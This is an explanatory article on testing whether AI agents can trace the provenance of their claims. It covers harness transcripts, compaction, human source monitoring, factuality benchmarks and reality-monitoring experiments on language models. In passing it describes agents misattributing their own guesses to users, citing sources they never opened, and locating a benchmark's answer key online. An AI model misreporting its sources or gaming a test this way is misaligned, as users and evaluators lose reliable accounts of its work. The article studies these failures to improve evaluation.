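# Testing whether AI agents know where their information came from

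## How an agent receives, writes and stores information

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, such as a web search, a file reader or a command line. A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. During a task, the agent receives information from the person who set it, from documents, from its tools and sometimes from other agents. It also writes plans, guesses, notes for later and summaries of the work so far. The text it writes accumulates alongside the text it receives, and a sentence in the final answer may be based on either.

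The provenance of a claim is where it came from and what happened to it on the way. A source attribution is a judgment about which source an item came from. The most basic attribution an agent could make is whether an item is its own output (text the model generated earlier) or a supplied item (information that reached the model from outside). Psychologists call the human ability to make this distinction reality monitoring. An agent that fails to make it may tell a user that the user said something the agent had only guessed. The guess may be correct, in which case the only error is about the source.

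### One task in six steps

Suppose the manager of a small public library asks an agent to work out next winter's heating budget, and mentions that the library will stay open late on two more evenings a week. The agent opens last year's energy report and finds that the building used 84,000 kilowatt-hours of gas over the winter. It queries a price-lookup tool, which returns 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. None of this information shows how the longer hours will affect gas use, so the model writes that use will probably rise by about 10 percent. It saves a note that expected use is 92,400 kilowatt-hours, at a cost of about €10,200. Then it tells the manager to budget €10,200.

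This example includes a request, a document, a tool result, a guess, a note and an answer. The final figure depends on the document, the tool result and the guess, but a reader can't tell from the figure which part came from which source.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. The model runs inside a harness, ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and keeps its logs. The harness puts the instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model generates either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the tool's output to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces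 a message for the user and the harness returns control to the user.

The growing text is the transcript. Codex sends it in full at every step, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The requests are stateless, so anything the model uses at step five must be in the text it receives at that step, including its own earlier words. After the model in the library task writes its note, the 10 percent guess comes back to it as input, a little below the energy report. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes the same arrangement for the Claude models, in which each response "becomes part of a future input".

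In the transcript, the report, the price and the guess are all sequences of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text). Role tags keep them apart by labelling each passage as coming from the user, the model, the system or a tool. The tags are meant to settle whose instructions count for more, and they only partly record who wrote a passage. Bolin explains that in Codex the role indicates how much weight the content should have, with system highest, followed by developer, user and assistant (the model).

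A message's role doesn't always show who wrote it. Codex inserts a software-written message describing the current working directory and command shell, but gives it the role "user". It adds another if the directory changes partway through. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a worked example from Anthropic, also puts tool results in messages with the role "user". Each result is in a block whose type marks it as a tool result and which includes the ID of the call that produced it. OpenAI's format has an equivalent. A test that looks only at the role will miss this information.

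In He's example, the agent reads eight long review documents about organisms used in ageing research, from yeast to rhesus monkeys, takes notes and writes a comparison. The final transcript holds about 335,000 tokens, and 96 percent of them are file contents. The model's commentary and its tool calls, which contain the notes, make up less than 4 percent, and the user's words about a tenth of one percent.

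### Where a claim can come from

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent provenance, lists the materials of an agent run, including user queries, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory items, the agent's intermediate claims and messages from other agents. A claim can also come from training, which gave the model its general knowledge before the task began, so there are seven possible sources to consider when attributing a claim.

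| Source | Example from the library task | Where it stands in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Longer opening hours usually mean more heating | Nowhere, until the model writes it out as its own text |
| User | Two more late evenings a week | A user message |
| Document | 84,000 kilowatt-hours last winter | Output of the file reader, or text that the user pasted in |
| Tool | 11 cents per kilowatt-hour | A tool result |
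| Another agent | None here; a second agent might have supplied an estimate | A message or a tool result, depending on the harness |
| Own inference | Gas use will rise by about 10 percent | The model's own text |
| Stored note | 92,400 kilowatt-hours, reread a month later | A tool result, although the model wrote the note |

These categories overlap. Documents usually arrive through a tool, so "the tool returned it" and "the energy report contains it" can both be right answers about the same number. A stored note always has an earlier source. To account fully for the 92,400 figure, an agent would have to say that the report gave 84,000, that the model raised this by 10 percent on its own guess, and that the result was then saved. Test designers have to decide in advance how much of that history an answer must include.

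Wang and colleagues also distinguish between what influenced a claim and what supports it. A tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The library manager's remark about late evenings influenced the 10 percent figure, since the model would otherwise have had no reason to adjust anything, but the manager never gave a percentage. An agent that reported "you told me to expect a 10 percent rise" would be right that the manager influenced the figure but wrong that the manager supplied it.

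### Notes, memory stores and compaction

The transcript cannot keep growing forever, because a single call to a model has room for only so many tokens, including the ones the model generates. This limit is called the context window. Models also reportedly recall details less accurately as the window fills, well before the limit. Harnesses therefore shorten the transcript or move text out of it, and each method affects the traces of where information came from differently.

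A memory store is a database or file in which the agent keeps notes for later steps or sessions. In He's code, the model calls a memory tool to save a note. When it calls the tool again to read the note, the harness returns the contents as a tool result. The same words can therefore appear twice in one transcript, first in the model's own call and later as text from outside the model. A new session contains only the second copy. The call that fetched the note shows that it came from the memory store, but whether a reader can tell a guess from a meter reading depends on how the model worded the note, and the wording often doesn't preserve that distinction.

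Tool-result clearing is the mildest kind of shortening. The harness replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and keeps everything else, including the record of each call. After clearing, the library transcript would still show that the agent had opened the energy report, along with everything the model wrote about it, but the report itself would be gone unless the agent opened it again. When someone asks about sources, the model therefore still has its own output to consult, but not the supplied items that were cleared.

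Compaction goes further and replaces a long transcript with a shorter summary so that work can continue. He describes it as flattening everything into the summary, including user messages, the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and even earlier summaries. In one run of the ageing-research task, compaction happened after the agent had read all eight documents. The model wrote a summary of about 2,800 tokens, and the next request contained 5,635 tokens in total. The agent then finished the job without reopening any document, so anything from them in its final comparison came through its own paraphrase. He also searched the summary for six facts and found the three central ones, but not the three that were single cells in appendix tables.

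A bare-bones version of compaction, included to show the mechanism, returns the model's summary in a message with the role "user", under a heading that identifies it as a conversation summary. A model that went by the role alone would mistake its own paraphrase for the user's words. Anthropic's production service returns the summary in a separate, typed block, so this hazard comes more from home-made harnesses than from compaction itself.

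The documentation for Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), lists several ways to shorten the message history: a provider's built-in compaction, a model-written summary, removing selected content such as tool results and reasoning, and plain trimming. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to summarize only the older turns and keep recent ones word for word. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so an outside tester has to question the model afterwards to find out what the item preserves about sources. The harness may well have kept the full original in its logs, but the model works from the shortened transcript.

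### Source monitoring in human memory

People have a version of the same problem, which psychologists have studied for decades. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring to explain how people distinguish memories of what they thought or imagined from memories of what they perceived, and why they sometimes confuse the two. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out a wider framework that covers judgments about any source. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives everyday examples, such as wondering whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it, or whether you read something in a tabloid or a news magazine. A harmless failure is telling a joke to the person you heard it from.

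The framework's central claim is that people work out a memory's source from its features, because memories do not normally come with a label giving their source. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, sort these features into details of place and time, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the mental operations that produced the thought. On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the effort of generating them. People therefore attribute a memory full of sights and sounds to experience, and one that mostly contains reasoning to thought.

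This works only on average, because some dreams are more vivid than some real events. Garrison and colleagues cite an experiment in which people heard some words from a speaker and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own. People make most of these judgments quickly, but they can also check a memory more slowly against other knowledge. For example, someone may vividly remember Frank talking at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that week. According to Johnson and Mitchell, the same process produces both correct and mistaken attributions.

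People also mistake something they imagined for something they perceived more often than the reverse. One explanation is that they expect to remember the effort of producing a thought, so when they remember none, they conclude that the thought came from someone else. This bias is different from an inability to tell the two sources apart, and a test of source attribution has to measure each separately.

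In one respect, hardly any of this carries over to a language model. The transcript may still hold the exact words, with their tags, so the model can look up the source instead of inferring it. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models a word-pair task from human research. The models recognised their own words every time when the question followed at once, but often failed after a longer stretch of conversation. These failures suggest that a model may not use a tag even when it is in the transcript.

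Remembered mental effort has a rough counterpart in the reasoning text that many models generate before they answer. In the library task, a line of reasoning such as "no figure for this, assume 10 percent" would be the best available evidence that the number was a guess. Whether that line remains at the next turn depends on the provider and the harness. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2025, the service removed earlier reasoning from later turns. On newer Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, it can stay in context if the developer's code sends it back. Unlike human traces of effort, which fade or blur, this text is either in the input or missing. Sensory detail has even less of a counterpart, at least for text, because sentences from the energy report and from the model differ only in their wording and tags.

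The tags on the original passages are lost when compaction replaces those passages or when a new session starts from stored notes. The model then has only a statement, its wording, and any mention of its origin that the statement includes, which puts it much closer to the position of a person relying on memory. The analogy with human memory is therefore weakest for short tasks and improves as tasks get longer. It holds from the start for knowledge from training, because that knowledge never had a tag in the transcript.

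## What factual accuracy scores leave out

Most factual tests of language models compare each answer with a correct one and count the matches. The count is the same whether the model read the answer in a document, remembered it from training or guessed. That is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but two agents with the same count can still differ a great deal in how easily someone can find and fix their errors.

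### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose agents A and B each write a report of 100 claims. Each agent takes 80 claims from documents, all of them true, and guesses the other 20, half of which are true. Both agents score 90 percent on a test of accuracy.

Suppose agents A and B each write a report with 100 claims, ten of them false. Agent A can say which 20 of its claims were guesses, and all ten errors are among them. An editor who wants to find every error in A's report only has to check those 20 claims. Agent B can't identify its guesses, so the editor has to check all 100. With time for only 20 checks, an editor who picked B's claims at random would find about two of the ten errors on average.

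A's memory of which claims it guessed doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If A named 20 claims as guesses and 15 of them really were guesses, the editor would miss five guesses, of which two or three would be false. The report would end up with 97 or 98 true claims.

Real documents are sometimes wrong, unlike the ones in this example so far. Suppose the 80 sourced claims came from eight documents, ten from each, and a month later a publisher retracts one of them. Agent A also recorded which document each claim came from and which guesses it based on each claim, so it withdraws the ten claims from the retracted document and any guesses that depended on them. Some of these may still be true, but A no longer has a good reason to assert them.

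If agent B searched the retracted document for statements that match its claims, it would withdraw some claims that it took from a sound document, because the retracted one also contained them. It would also keep guesses that it based on the retracted document if their wording appeared nowhere in it. In the library task, suppose the energy company withdraws its report because of a faulty meter. B should then withdraw the 84,000 kilowatt-hours, the 92,400 and the €10,200 budget, but a search of the report would find only the first.

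A needs to know more to respond to the retraction than to point the editor to its guesses. It can identify the guesses by telling its own output from supplied items, but for the retraction it has to know which document supplied each item and what A later did with that item.

### What the grader sees

In three factual test sets now in use, little of this affects the score. A second language model grades the answers in each set, and the table lists what that grader receives.

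| Test | What the tested model can draw on | What the grader sees |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Training | Question, reference answer, response |
| FACTS Parametric | Training | Question, reference answer, response |
| FACTS Search | Training and a web search tool | Question, reference answer, response |
| FACTS Grounding | Training and a document, with an instruction to use only the document | Request, document, response |
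| AA-Omniscience | Training | Question, reference answer, response |

SimpleQA Verified consists of 1,000 short questions, such as an artist's date of birth. Haas, Yona and colleagues (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025) selected them from the 4,326 in OpenAI's original SimpleQA (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024), removing near-duplicates, correcting or dropping faulty answers and keeping the harder questions. The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In its instructions, a sample response that names Barack Obama's daughters but adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to double-check counts as correct. A flat assertion would get the same mark, so a model gains nothing by admitting that it guessed.

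The research group Epoch AI runs the test in a way that encourages guessing. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, since August 2026 each question has come with a note calling the exercise a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Before then, models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. With the note, the average refusal rate across the models that Epoch AI retested fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. The note makes the scores a cleaner measure of what the models know, but it also removes nearly all the refusals, which had at least shown where some models were unsure.

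Google's FACTS suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), covers more sources. It averages the results of four tests, the three in the table and one on images. In the Search test, every model uses the same search engine, but the grader never sees what the search returned. Cheng and colleagues removed questions that one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer without searching, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee a question requires a search, because models differ in what they learned in training. A correct response may still come from a page the model found, from its training or from a lucky guess. The paper also reports how many searches each model made per question, but a model can search several times and then answer from memory.

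The Grounding test comes closest to testing provenance. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and writes a long answer. Two judge models pass the answer only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, and they also reject answers too vague to meet the request. A model could still pass by writing the same facts from training without using the document. In March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.2 led this test with 76 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 86 percent and Parametric with 79 percent.

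AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than a refusal. They tell models that it is better to admit not knowing than to be wrong, and they compute an index:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

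Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. When the test came out in November 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8, and a model that refused every question would have come fourth with 0. The current edition, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but its score of 46 implies that it also answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly.

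A newer test from Google DeepMind, Humanity's First Exam, measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top model scored 92.4 percent. Consistency is useful to measure, but it doesn't show where an answer came from either, since a model can repeat the same guess every time.

### Why calibration doesn't fill the gap

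Perhaps a model doesn't need to identify its sources if it is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70 percent of the claims a calibrated model makes with 70 percent confidence are true. The AA-Omniscience index rewards a rough form of calibration, because a model scores higher if it answers only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The index can't distinguish agent A from agent B, though. Both would score 80, with 90 claims right and 10 wrong. If A declined to make its 20 guesses, it would have 80 right and none wrong and would still score 80, because guesses that are right half the time add as many points as they lose.

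Asking agents how confident they are in each claim gives more information, but even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help an editor decide what to check. Suppose B gives every claim 90 percent confidence. Since 90 of its 100 claims are true, B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which claims to check. A gives its sourced claims 100 percent and its guesses 50 percent, and is also perfectly calibrated. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better, and A gets 0.05 while B gets 0.09. A good method of scoring confidence therefore does capture A's advantage in the first example, where the editor only wanted to know which claims were doubtful.

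No way of scoring confidence can help with the retraction, because a probability doesn't identify the document a claim came from. Suppose an agent C states the same confidences as A but has forgotten which document each claim came from. C's Brier score is also 0.05. When the publisher retracts one document, A withdraws the ten claims that came from it, but C can't tell which of its 80 confident claims those are.

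An agent's confidence in a claim also doesn't show whether the agent produced the claim itself or someone supplied it. For example, an agent may be right to be 95 percent confident in its own arithmetic and only 60 percent confident in a figure from an anonymous forum.

A tester also cannot simply ask a model how sure it is about the source. In the delayed part of their word-pair experiment, Ranjan and colleagues collected 72,000 source judgments with confidence ratings. After they accounted for other factors, the correctness of a judgment did not predict the model's confidence, which depended far more on which model was answering. Several of the models were small, so newer ones may do better, but a tester would have to check this before relying on their ratings.

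### What attribution tests add

Other tests check whether a source supports a claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) defines a standard called AIS, or "attributable to identified sources". Human judges put "according to this source" in front of a statement and decide whether it still holds. Gao and colleagues automated a similar check the same year in a benchmark called ALCE. The tested model writes an answer with citations, and another model checks whether the cited passages together support each sentence and whether each citation contributes to that support.

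These tests catch errors that a plain accuracy score misses. A true sentence with an irrelevant citation fails, as it should, because a reader who followed the citation would find no support for the sentence. But the tests check only whether the cited text supports the claim, not whether the claim came from that text. An agent can write a sentence from what it learned in training, then search for a page that agrees and cite it. The citation passes even though the sentence didn't come from the page. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) review the field in *TROVE* and observe that systems typically add citations after writing the text.

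A claim can also come from a source that does not support it. If the agent in the library task misread 84,000 in the energy report as 48,000, the wrong figure would still have come from that report. An attribution test would rightly fail the claim because the report does not support it, but someone trying to fix the error would also want to know that the agent misread the report rather than inventing the figure.

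TROVE goes further than its predecessors by requiring a model to trace each sentence of a finished text to the sentences it derives from in the source documents and name the relationship: quotation, compression (which includes paraphrase), inference, or something else, such as negation. One sentence can have several sources with different relationships. An answer in this form could show that the report gave 84,000 and that 92,400 was inferred from it, which a bare citation can't do.

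The reference answers in TROVE come from comparing texts after they were written. Three search methods found candidate source sentences for each target sentence, GPT-4o chose among those that at least two methods had found, and eight graduate students checked its choices against the documents and added any sources it had missed. The students spent about 510 hours on 5,199 sentences. Zhu and colleagues had some of the work done twice to measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 for identifying the source sentences and from 0.49 to 0.62 for classifying their relationship to the target sentence, so careful readers often disagree about whether a sentence summarises its source or draws an inference from it.

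This kind of matching is probably a good guide to where a sentence came from in a summary of a few news articles. It is less reliable when the agent already knows much of what its documents contain, or has paraphrased them in its own notes. A test designer who controls the agent's run can get better evidence by recording what entered the transcript and when, though that record doesn't prove which item the model used.

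Tests of professional work have also started to include checks against documents. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Graders look for hallucinations by comparing the work with the task's source documents. This too checks whether claims are supported, but a single material unsupported claim loses all credit for the task, whereas it would barely change an average over many claims.

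### Knowing a source and using that knowledge

An agent could also identify every source correctly and then ignore what it knows about them. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this with invented documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, which the models couldn't have learned about in training. Each document imitated a particular kind of source, from an encyclopedia to fan fiction, and had a matching web address. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a fan-fiction story remembers it as $9.5 billion.

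When two documents disagreed, the models did fairly well at choosing the more reliable one, especially models that reason before answering. The models did much worse when the only relevant document was unreliable. Their instructions were to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say they didn't know if nothing reliable was available. Every model still gave an answer from the unreliable source more than 35 percent of the time, and most did so nearly every time. When asked separately, all of them could say which kinds of source were more reliable.

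The models tested date from 2025 and earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The gap between saying a source is poor and acting on that judgment still matters for test design, because if a test only checks whether an agent can say where a claim came from, it will miss an agent that answers correctly and then relies on the claim anyway.

### Is a true answer enough?

One might object that most users only want the right answer. The library manager needs a budget that holds up over the winter and may never care whether the 10 percent came from a document or from the model. Tracking sources takes effort, and an answer full of notes about them is tiresome to read. There will also be fewer errors to fix if models keep getting more accurate.

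This objection seems right for a quick question where a mistake would do little harm. Provenance is also no substitute for accuracy, since an agent can report its sources perfectly and draw all its claims from bad ones. But the objection depends on the user knowing that the answer is true, and the manager has no answer key to check against, as a benchmark does. If she learns that the 10 percent is a guess, she can ring the heating engineer before she signs anything. She probably won't if she believes the figure came from the energy report.

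Some statements are also partly about their source. "You approved the €10,200" is false if the manager never did, even if the figure is sensible. Benchmarks seldom include such statements because their questions are about the world, but agents routinely make them when they report on their work. These mistakes can also spread during long tasks. Ranjan and colleagues warn that a model which confuses sources may treat its own inventions as facts from the user, or fail to update when someone corrects it.

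Even people who care only about accuracy have a reason to ask where answers come from. Dammu (*Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, 2026) points out that an agent with web access can find a benchmark's own questions and answers online. When that happens, its score shows that it found the answer key. Dammu concludes that evaluations should measure both whether agents answer correctly and whether they reliably use the right evidence.

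### Five different failures

"The agent got the source wrong" can describe several different problems. They need different tests, and fixing one may leave the others untouched.

An agent fails at reality monitoring when it mistakes its own output for information it was given. For example, it might treat the 10 percent rise it generated as something the manager said or the energy report contained.

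An agent can also correctly identify a claim as its own output and still trust it too much. If asked, it might say that the 10 percent was its own guess, yet still commit the library to a fixed contract for 92,400 kilowatt-hours. This can look just like the previous failure, because in both cases the agent acts on a guess as if it were a measurement. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask the agent where the claim came from and measure how much the agent relies on it.

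An agent loses the source when it still has a claim but nothing available to it shows where the claim came from. This would happen if the saved note contained only "expected use: 92,400 kWh" and a new session began from that note. The agent's best answer is then that it doesn't know, and a test should accept that answer. If the agent names a source anyway, it makes a second error.

An agent counts one source several times when it treats repetitions of the same information as independent confirmation. Suppose the energy report, a council newsletter that quotes it and the agent's own note all give 84,000 kilowatt-hours. The agent may know exactly where it read each figure and still conclude that three sources agree, even though all three depend on one gas meter.

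Finally, an agent can report the wrong source for a claim. It might say the gas consumption figure came from the price-lookup tool, or cite a government website it never opened. Any confusion earlier in the task can lead to this, but an agent may also use the energy report correctly throughout, with the report still in its transcript, and then put the wrong citation in its final answer.

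## Testing whether a model can tell its own words from supplied ones

Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair experiments, published in July 2026, test reality monitoring directly. In some pairs the model received both words, such as "sugar" and "sweet", and had to copy the second. In others it received one word, such as "sandpaper", and had to fill a blank with a word of its own. The researchers then asked whether the second word had come from the task or from the model, either straight away or after a run of other pairs. This is much simpler than anything an agent does at work, but the tester always knows the right answer because they decide which pairs have a blank.

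### Separating discrimination from a lean

Suppose a model answers questions about 100 of its own words and 100 supplied ones. It says "own" for 38 of its own words and 24 of the supplied words, so it is right about 38 own words and 76 supplied words, or 57 percent overall. The model answers "supplied" for most words of both kinds, which raises its score on supplied words. A model that remembered nothing could score well on them in the same way, so the higher score doesn't show that the model is better at recognising supplied words.

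Signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists use for this kind of task, splits the result into two numbers. Let H be the share of own words that the model calls "own", and F the share of supplied words that it calls "own". Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. Discrimination, d′, is 0 when the model labels both kinds of word "own" equally often. It is negative when the model labels supplied words "own" more often, which means it tells the two kinds apart but reverses the labels. Response bias, c, is 0 when the model favours neither answer, positive when it favours "supplied", and negative when it favours "own".

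In the example, z(0.38) is about −0.31 and z(0.24) about −0.71, so d′ is about 0.40 and c about 0.5. Here is the same model next to two others:

| Model | Own words called "own" | Supplied words called "own" | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 38 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 57% | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Same accuracy, no lean | 57 of 100 | 43 of 100 | 57% | 0.35 | 0 |
| Always says "supplied" | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 0 | 2.6 |

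A model that always says "supplied" is right about every supplied word but cannot tell them from its own. Very small models do this. psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task*, a tutorial for the software that ran the study, includes a demonstration in which a model with 360 million parameters said that all four second words had come from the task, although two were its own.

The formulas fail when a proportion is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Ranjan and colleagues used a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count of "own" answers and 1 to each total, so 0 of 100 becomes 0.5 of 101. With few questions, the correction also limits how high d′ can go. A model that answers perfectly gets a d′ of 2.77 with five own and five supplied words, and 3.38 with ten of each.

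The models also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. The Type 2 AUC (area under the curve) measures how well these ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. For example, if a model gives three correct answers with ratings of 6, 5 and 4, and two wrong ones with ratings of 5 and 3, there are six possible pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in four pairs, the lower rating in one, and the same rating in one, so the Type 2 AUC is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and a lower value means that the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

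The Goodman–Kruskal gamma coefficient is similar but ignores ties. It is the number of pairings that go the right way minus the number that go the wrong way, divided by their total, which here gives (4 − 1) ÷ 5, or 0.6. Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Neither measure can be calculated if the model gets every answer right, because there are no wrong answers to compare.

### Failing to copy the word

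A model can also misreport supplied words before anyone asks about their source. In another demonstration in the psychscanner tutorial, the 360-million-parameter model received "sugar" and "sweet" and reported the second word as "sugar". Ranjan and colleagues call this kind of error a reading hallucination.

Copying errors look like failures of memory if the test does not score them separately. Suppose a model receives "chair" and "cushion" but writes "table" in place of "cushion". The answer key lists the second word as supplied, but the question is about the word the model reported, and the model came up with "table" itself. If it answers "own", it loses a point even though that answer is arguably correct. A better memory for sources would not have prevented the copying mistake.

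People doing the original task rarely get a chance to make this mistake, because the experimenter controls what they see. But an agent can make it whenever it copies a number from a document, as when the library's agent misreads 84,000 as 48,000.

### How the experiments worked

The study used six models that anyone can download. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion. One of each size had gone through quantization-aware training, which prepares a model to run at lower numerical precision. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The word pairs came from 36 lists that psychologists use to induce false memories, and the same laboratory had already used them with people.

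In the first experiment, the models answered the questions about each word pair before moving on to the next. In the single-turn condition, one reply had to contain the second word, a rating of how related the two words were, a judgment of the source and a confidence rating. In the trial-chain condition, the model gave the same four answers over four turns. Each model judged 144 of its own words and 144 supplied words in each condition, for a total of 3,456 trials across all models.

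The second experiment, the episodic chain, put a delay between the words and the questions. The model first went through a list of word pairs, copying or inventing the second word of each and rating how related the two words were. New instructions then announced a test in which the model was given only the first word of each pair and had to say whether the second had been supplied. A set size of 20 meant ten pairs followed by ten questions, and a set size of 40 meant twenty of each. In both, half of the second words were supplied and half were the model's own.

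In half the runs, each new message began with feedback on the model's previous answer. Each of the two set sizes was used with and without feedback, which made four conditions. Each model completed 200 runs in each condition, for a total of 4,800 runs and 72,000 scored questions.

### With the pair still in view

The models had a perfect record on their own words in both conditions of the first experiment. This was easy because the blank was either in the same message or a few lines further up.

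Results for supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3 got 94.4 percent right in the single-turn condition and 100 percent in the trial chain, while Gemma 12B got only 47.9 percent right in the trial chain. Failure to copy the word was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer. When a model failed to copy it, the odds of a correct source judgment were roughly one-fiftieth of what they were otherwise.

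Splitting the task into four turns (the trial chain) made Gemma 12B better at copying supplied words but worse at judging their source. In the single-turn condition, it failed to copy 63 percent of the words but judged the source correctly for all 53 that it did copy. In the trial chain, it failed to copy only 10 percent but judged the source correctly for just 53.5 percent of the 129 words it copied correctly. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both changes, so copying errors and source errors need separate scores.

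The d′ values from the first experiment are not very informative. Every model correctly identified all of its own words, so H was the same for all of them and d′ depended only on how often a model called supplied words its own. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the values with caution.

### After a delay

The delay reversed the pattern. Without feedback, the models were now right about most supplied words and wrong about most of their own:

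| | Supplied words right | Own words right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

In Ranjan and colleagues' results without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most of the models, so those models could hardly tell supplied words from their own. They mostly answered "supplied", and that alone produces high accuracy on supplied words and low accuracy on own words. This suggests a simpler explanation than supplied words being easier to remember, the view Ranjan and colleagues lean towards when they link the result to the human theory that perceived items leave richer traces.

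The version of Gemma 27B with quantization-aware training is an extreme case. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback, it classified all of its own words as supplied, and in the other 24 it classified all of them correctly. A model that remembered some pairs and forgot others would have given a mixture of right and wrong answers within each run.

Llama 3.3 was the exception, with an average d′ of 2.01 at set size 20 and 1.62 at set size 40. A d′ of 2 with no bias toward either answer corresponds to about 84 percent accuracy. If the other five models were guessing, the six would average about 56 percent. The actual average was 57.4 percent, so Llama 3.3 alone could account for nearly all of the group's apparent ability.

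Copying errors explain much less here than in the first experiment. Without feedback, the models' accuracy on supplied words was 79 percent when they had copied the word correctly and 68 percent when they hadn't. With feedback, the models did slightly worse on the words they had copied correctly.

These failures are odd because the transcript normally still contained the answer. To find out where the second word for "sandpaper" came from, a model only had to check whether the message that introduced "sandpaper" supplied the word or left a blank. Role tags are little help with this, because the model wrote the second word in its own turn whether it was copying the word or inventing it. The required reply had room only for a judgment and a confidence rating, so the models could not first work through the transcript in writing.

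The wording of the instructions may have made the task harder. They describe the test word as coming from a pair for which "you reported the same word as word_2 or imagined it", which is hard to parse. A model that misunderstood the question would get a d′ near zero even if it could have found the right message. A control question on the same transcript, such as "did this pair have a blank?", would distinguish misunderstanding the question from failing to find the message, but the study doesn't include one.

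### What the feedback gave away

Feedback hardly changed average accuracy, which went from 57.4 to 56.6 percent. But the six models together judged words to be their own more often, so accuracy on their own words rose by 18 points and accuracy on supplied words fell by 20.

In people, feedback about accuracy seems to help. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024), in *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, compared it with feedback about speed and found that it improved both people's identification of words they had imagined and their confidence judgments about those words.

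However, the feedback to the models included source labels as well as verdicts. While the model was working through the list, the feedback on each pair began with a line such as "Last trial was an imagined trial type" or its "perceived" equivalent. By the time the questions came, the transcript therefore contained a written source label for every pair except perhaps the last. The condition without feedback had no such labels. A difference between the two conditions could come from learning from corrections, reading the labels, or being confused by them, and the design can't separate these.

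Llama 3.3's d′ at set size 20 rose from 2.01 without feedback to 2.28 with it, not far below the maximum of 2.77. The model may have got better at tracking its own words, or it may equally have looked up some of the labels.

At set size 20 with feedback, Gemma 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, meaning it called supplied words "own" more often than it did its own words. Ranjan and colleagues call this response inversion and relate it to work by Kumaran and colleagues on how strongly models react to contradiction.

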